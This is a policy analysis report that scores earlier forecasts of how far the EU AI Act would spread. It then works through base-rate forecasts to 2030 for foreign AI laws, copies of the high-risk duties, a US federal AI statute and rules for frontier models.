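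These cases show that companies are willing to sell different AI features in different markets. None of them tests the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the main causes were privacy and competition law.

In January 2026, after people used Musk's Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children, X announced some restrictions for all users and blocked other kinds of image only where they were illegal. Authorities in Europe, Asia and California had all reacted, so the EU was one source of pressure among several. The scandal also helped to bring about the EU's own ban on such systems, which was still almost a year away.

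### Scores for the forecasts of 2022 to 2024

These verdicts are as of December 2026. "Too early" means that the relevant duty has not started, that nobody has measured its effect, or that the result is still undecided. The first table covers Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts, except those they marked "unclear".

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The EU would be the first large jurisdiction with a comprehensive AI law | Right | South Korea's parliament passed its act seven months after the Council approved the EU's |
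| Governments would copy mainly by using the EU's text as a blueprint | Right | Vietnam adopted a similar design before the EU had applied its own high-risk rules |
| Conditions on market access would play little part | Right | The EU offers no AI equivalent of an adequacy decision |
| Smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU would be the likeliest to copy | Partly right | Vietnam fits, but Switzerland chose another approach |
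| Governments might copy the high-risk requirements | Too early | Of the 16 G20 countries outside the EU, South Korea comes closest, with four of seven |
| China was more likely to follow than the United States | Too early | Neither has a national law of this kind |
| American influence would start with the states | Right | Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 |
| Companies bound by state laws might then seek a federal law | Partly right | They sought federal action, but mainly to override the states |
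| American federal rules were unlikely to spread abroad | Right | Congress has passed no general AI law to copy |
| Most bans would not change products worldwide | Right | No large supplier is known to have withdrawn a product everywhere because of them |
| The ban on manipulation might do so | Too early | Nobody has measured its effect on social media |
| Makers of regulated products would apply the requirements worldwide | Too early | The duties start in August 2028 |
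| Suppliers of worker-management, biometric and legal software might do so | Too early | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Suppliers for government and regional uses would not | Too early | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Some developers of foundation models would follow the Act worldwide | Partly right | Several apply similar safety policies everywhere, but they began before the code |
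| Some companies would show AI notices worldwide | Too early | The EU duty is four months old |
| International standards could spread the EU's approach | Too early | The European bodies have published only one of the standards they need |
| Other governments would copy new EU rules on AI liability | Too early | The revised directive applies from 9 December 2026, and the Commission withdrew the other proposal |

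Six of the 18 forecasts were right, three were partly right and nine cannot yet be judged. None was clearly wrong, partly because forecasts worded with "might" or "likely for some" are hard to contradict. Three of the six correct forecasts also said that something would not happen, which was the easiest kind of forecast for the privacy lawyers to get right too.

The other forecasters made bolder claims.

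| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, 2023 | The Act was "already a blueprint for the whole world" | Wrong | No country outside the EU had yet passed a law modelled on it, and few have since |
| Engler, for Brookings | The EU would not set the world's AI rules alone | Right | South Korea, China and California all made important choices of their own |
| Engler | International platforms would change their systems for everyone | Too early | Most of the relevant duties start in December 2027 |
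| Engler | Most websites would show chatbot notices everywhere | Too early | Nobody has yet compared sites across countries |
| Bradford | Democracies would prefer the EU's approach to the American one | Too early | South Korea leans towards the EU, while Japan prefers lighter rules |
| Pagallo and Gikay | Ambiguity or excessive regulation would make the Act a poor model | Partly right | The EU itself needed more time, but Vietnam still followed it |
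| Almada and Radu | The Act's weaknesses would spread with it | Too early | Neither the original nor the copies have a record on high-risk systems |
| Oxford Analytica | The Act would have limited reach | Right | Few governments have copied it closely |
| Center for AI Policy | Large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply at home too | Partly right | They stayed, but some withheld features, and compliance at home is unproven |

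Von der Leyen's statement is the easiest to score because it described the present. Bradford's is the hardest because a democracy can combine the two approaches, as South Korea has done by pairing EU-style categories with very small fines.

Siegmann and Anderljung, like Engler, were most confident that makers of medical devices and similar products would apply the EU's requirements worldwide. That forecast will be among the last that anyone can check. Many manufacturers are likely to prepare before August 2028, but a device already on the market by then can stay there unchanged, so even the first results may show little.

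## Forecasting the spread of AI rules to 2030 from this record

Turning a base rate into a forecast takes four steps: defining the event and its deadline, choosing comparable past cases, calculating how often the event happened in them, and adjusting for how the new case differs. The last step depends on judgment, so the final probabilities below are illustrative. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and recalculate.

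| Question | What counts |
|---|---|
| How many countries outside the EU will have a binding horizontal AI law by the end of 2030? | A national statute in force on 31 December 2030 covers AI across sectors and puts at least one duty on private companies that an authority can enforce with a fine or an order |
| How many of those laws will have AI Act-style duties for high-risk systems? | By the same date, companies must meet at least five of the AI Act's seven requirements |
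| Will the US Congress pass a general AI safety or transparency law by the end of 2028? | A bill becomes law that makes private companies test AI systems, disclose information about them or report incidents, and it covers more than one use, industry or age group |
| Will rules for the most capable models spread from California, the EU or China by the end of 2030? | At least two national governments outside the EU, the US and China have such a rule in force, and official documents or shared drafting point to that source |

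"Countries" here means UN members that were outside the EU in December 2026, plus Taiwan. The list leaves out Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein because they have to adopt most of the EU's single-market law anyway. That leaves 164 countries. The test for Congress follows the RAND Forecasting Initiative in excluding executive orders, funding bills and general privacy or cybersecurity laws. A law that only blocked state AI rules would not count either.

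### How AI differs from privacy and chemicals

AI changes faster than industrial chemicals or data processing did. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been up to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Such rapid progress gives legislators a reason to wait for the technology to settle before writing a long statute, but it also produces events that push governments to act. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. By July, White House officials who had spent months dismissing AI's security risks had changed their position remarkably, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

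Other countries will probably copy the AI Act more slowly because it offers them no reward like an adequacy decision. The effect may be small, because the EU's electronics rule spread widely without one, and the reward did not get Argentina or Canada to pass their privacy reforms.

The EU's delay is a stronger reason to expect other governments to copy its rules slowly before 2028 than afterwards. If the high-risk duties start in December 2027 as planned, those governments will have three years to see how they work before the end of 2030. That is enough time to learn something, but perhaps not enough to also pass a law and bring it into force.

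American opposition rarely stopped countries from copying European rules in the past, though tariffs are a stronger threat than lobbying. That opposition may also weaken, as Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections could bring closer ties to Europe. But some resistance is independent of American pressure. Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) notes that businesses and governments in the countries that might copy the rules also complain that AI laws could hamper growth.

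The EU has less economic weight than it had when it wrote the GDPR. Decarolis puts its share of world output at around 14%, down from more than a fifth ten years ago. Britain's departure and the way economists convert currencies probably explain part of that fall, but the EU's share has still declined.

Public concern about AI should make legislation more likely. In American polls cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. But voters also wanted privacy protection, and Congress never passed a general privacy law. American polls are also weak evidence of what legislators in Vietnam or Brazil will do.

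Political support for AI regulation has also shifted quickly. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in 2023 many governments put AI safety first and OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, before Washington turned against regulation. The IAPP called the passage of the AI Act in 2024 a "high-water mark" for comprehensive AI law. American political opinion has since shifted again, which is a good reason to give wide ranges for 2030.

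### How many binding AI laws

Three countries meet the test in December 2026: South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Japan and Taiwan have horizontal laws but cannot fine companies under them. Peru is borderline because its bans are in a regulation, not the statute.

A forecaster has to check the statutes themselves, because the count depends on its source as much as it did for privacy. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2026) covers 29 jurisdictions but not Kazakhstan, so anyone relying on it would miss a third of the current total. Comparitech's *AI legislation* scores 178 countries, but its entry for Vietnam describes a June 2025 law on the digital technology industry, not the AI law that followed in December.

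Several reference classes are defensible, and they give very different totals.

| Reference class | Rate | New laws in four years | Total at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding AI laws since December 2024 | 3 in two years | 6 | 9 |
| First privacy laws, 1973 to 1979 | 10 in seven years | 6 | 9 |
| Countries with a pending privacy bill, applied to 20 AI bills | 15% to 21% a year each | 10 to 12 | 13 to 15 |
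| First privacy laws since 2020 | 5.4 a year | 22 | 25 |

The 20 bills in the third row are an assumption. The Inter-Parliamentary Union keeps a long list of what parliaments are doing about AI, and says that the AI Act has influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Turkey. But the list also includes parliamentary debates and bills on single issues such as deepfakes, so a proper count of horizontal bills would require reading every entry.

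The choice of denominator can matter even more than the choice of class. Countries without a privacy law recently passed one at a rate of 9.4% a year. The same rate applied to the 161 countries without a binding AI law gives

3 + 161 × (1 − 0.906⁴) ≈ 55 laws,

more than twice the last row of the table, although both figures come from the recent history of privacy. That 9.4% describes countries that were among the last to act, when most of their neighbours already had laws they could copy. Almost every country is still in the opposite position on AI, so the 1970s are a better guide than the 2020s.

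The starting point is therefore about nine countries. Faster communication, public concern and a choice of laws to copy (South Korea's is lighter than the EU's) support a higher forecast, but industry objections, American pressure and the delay between passing a law and applying it limit how much higher it should go. This report's illustrative forecast is a median of 11 countries, with an 80% chance of a total between 6 and 22 and a 60% chance of at least ten. A forecaster who preferred the recent privacy figures would put the chance of at least ten above 90%.

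A median of 11 implies that each country without a law has about a 1.3% chance a year of passing one and bringing it into force. The right forecast for most individual countries is therefore that they will not have a law in force by 2030.

### How many will copy the high-risk duties

Only Vietnam's law now counts as following the EU closely, with five of the seven requirements. South Korea's has four. If eight more countries pass binding laws, which is the median forecast, the next step is to estimate how many of those laws will follow the EU closely.

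One of the three binding AI laws so far meets five of the seven requirements. If a third of the eight further laws also do, the total would be about four. The GDPR significantly influenced up to half of the privacy laws outside Europe, which would suggest a total of up to five, but "significant influence" is a looser test. At least seven of the 16 G20 countries outside the EU have some law like REACH on chemicals, but the main duties of a REACH-style law apply in only one, South Korea. A seventh of the eight further AI laws is about one, which would give a lower total of two.

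REACH deserves more weight than the GDPR here because the AI Act's high-risk duties share the features that slowed the copying of REACH. Both depend on long technical files and on officials who can assess them. The EU has also had trouble getting its own AI Act system ready. On the other hand, the missing technical standards should eventually appear, and a small country could then adopt a tested package. Brazil's lower house might also pass a version of the Senate's bill that meets the test.

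The author's illustrative forecast has a median of three countries, with an 80% range of one to six. Based on REACH alone, the median would be two.

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that governments "might" copy these requirements. The related test proposed earlier for that forecast was whether at least four of the 16 G20 countries would have them in force by the end of 2030. None has them now. Six and a half years after the EU adopted REACH, none of the 16 had a copy of it in force except Britain, which was then an EU member. This report's estimate of the chance that at least four countries will meet the 2030 deadline is about 5%.

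### Whether Congress will pass a general AI law

Congress's record on privacy gives a low starting point. It passed no general privacy law in any of the eight years from 2019 to 2026. That does not make the chance zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/10, or 10% a year. Over two years that becomes

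1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Congress reformed American chemicals law once in the ten years after REACH, which gives the same estimate. Pending privacy bills in other countries passed at a rate of 15% to 21% a year, which implies a probability of 28% to 38%.

The record is more hopeful after a crisis. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking less than two years after Lehman Brothers failed. But it passed no general privacy law after hackers took the data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Congress acted after two of these four crises, but the true rate is probably below 50% because people forget crises that led to no law.

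The election has changed how many Republican votes the Democrats need to pass a bill. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) expected them to have about 56 of the 100 senators and up to 261 of the 435 representatives (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on a bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

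The main obstacle is therefore getting President Trump's signature. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, gives AI legislation "steep odds" while he is in office because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. It also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. He says Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year, and a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

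Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light rules. Light rules would be enough for this question, since a law requiring only disclosure would count. Several proposals go further. Fortune (2026) mentions the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and a Senate bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. The largest companies are less hostile to regulation than they were. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), and in September it urged congressional offices to "act now", according to the IAPP.

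The hardest issue is whether a federal law should override state laws. Bullock called Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on state laws. Hashim expects large majorities to let Democrats write a tougher bill with narrower limits. That would help the bill through the House, but Trump could be less likely to sign it, because it would remove much of what he and the industry want in exchange for accepting regulation.

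Democrats were also split in June between compromise and sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Irwin and colleagues describe several camps in the party since the election, including one that would start by turning California's and New York's disclosure rules into federal law. One party insider told them there was no plan, only factions fighting each other.

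Live forecasts mostly predate the election. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 at 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus, 2025) and 25% that November (Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). By June 2026 the estimate was 35% again, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' page about compulsory testing for catastrophic risks. The safety-check question is broader than the one here because an executive order would count, but narrower because a law that required only disclosure would not. In July 2026, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance to Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers only 2026.

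Splitting the event in two makes the judgment easier to inspect. Suppose there is a 65% chance that both houses pass a qualifying bill by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that such a bill then becomes law. The result is

0.65 × 0.60 = 39%.

The 65% is far above the record on privacy because of the election and because the companies have changed their position. The 60% is based on the assumption that Congress will mostly send Trump bills it has reason to think he will accept. Multiplying the two gives the author's illustrative estimate of about 40%, though anything from 25% to 55% would be reasonable. A forecaster who relied only on the privacy record would stay near 20%.

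Leicht argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time to pass an AI law would be right after the midterms, before the next primaries. If 24 of the 39 percentage points are for 2027 and 15 are for 2028, then a 2027 without a law should lower the forecast of one by the end of 2028 from 39% to 15/76, or about 20%.

Hashim's own forecast is much bolder. He suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass "in the first few months of next year". Privacy lawyers who expected a law by a certain date were right three times out of 17, and many of their bills were further along than this one, which nobody has yet introduced. The chance that it passes by the end of April 2027 seems to be less than 10%. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) made a more pessimistic forecast, which has held up so far. It said in September that the chance to act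 before the midterms had essentially gone, and Congress passed nothing.

A major incident would change all these numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes damage on the scale of a national scandal before the end of 2028, and that the chance of a law is 55% if it does and 23% if it does not. The overall chance is again 39%, but a forecaster should raise it to 55% if the incident happens. The two conditional figures are guesses, and better ones may be hard to find. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but whether they can handle conditional ones is still an open problem.

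### Where rules for the most capable models will come from

Rules for the most capable models resemble the EU's electronics rule more than its chemicals rule, REACH. They can be short, and they apply to few companies, which already follow similar rules. Of the five EU rules in the earlier base rates, the GDPR and the electronics rule each had at least two followers among the 16 G20 countries within about six years of adoption. The chemicals, emissions trading and airline rules had none. That gives a base rate of 40%, which is probably too high for an ordinary rule because these five are famous.

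The author would lower the estimate for the EU to 25%. The Commission can now fine model developers, so other governments will soon have cases to study. But a country with no large AI developer gains little from a rule of its own if testing done for Europe already covers the model its citizens use.

California's rules have spread abroad more slowly. Its 2003 rule on reporting data breaches had no general equivalent in Europe until the GDPR, and judging by that record, 10% would be generous. But its AI rules have some advantages, because most of the leading developers are based in the state and the requirements build on what they were already doing. California is also adding to these rules with a new law, SB 813, which the IAPP reports requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, with a date of January 2028. The author's illustrative figure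 for California is 25%. South Korea's act uses the same computing threshold but does not count towards this forecast, because it passed before California's law on the largest models.

California is more likely to influence Washington. If there is a 39% chance of a federal law, and a 70% chance that such a law would build on the disclosure rules of California and New York, the chance of both is about 27%. Such a law would probably make the Californian approach more attractive abroad.

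China gets 5%. It is promoting its own approach through the World Digital Organization, and countries that want more state control over information may well borrow from it. But China's rules cover public AI services in general and do not single out the most capable models, so most borrowing would fail this test. The figure would be much higher for a question about rules on AI-generated content.

If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one source would have two followers would be

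1 − (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 47%.

The same incidents and public concern would encourage copying from all three, so these outcomes would tend to happen together. That makes the chance of at least one lower than if they were independent, so 40% is a better figure.

An international agreement could make the source harder to identify. In Uuk's summary of the *Financial Times* report on Europe's new push for a global pact, von der Leyen cautions that working with Congress would take time. Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to back Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI. On the Metaculus list from June, forecasters gave a 47% chance to an international agency overseeing transformative AI before 2030, but only 12% to an AI treaty between the United States and China by 2030.

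The G7's Hiroshima Process already includes a looser international code of conduct. The process has the support of 66 countries and regions, according to PPC Land, and Taiwan's AI act refers to the code. A country that requires developers to manage severe risks in 2030 could be following that code, in which case it would not count toward any of the three sources.
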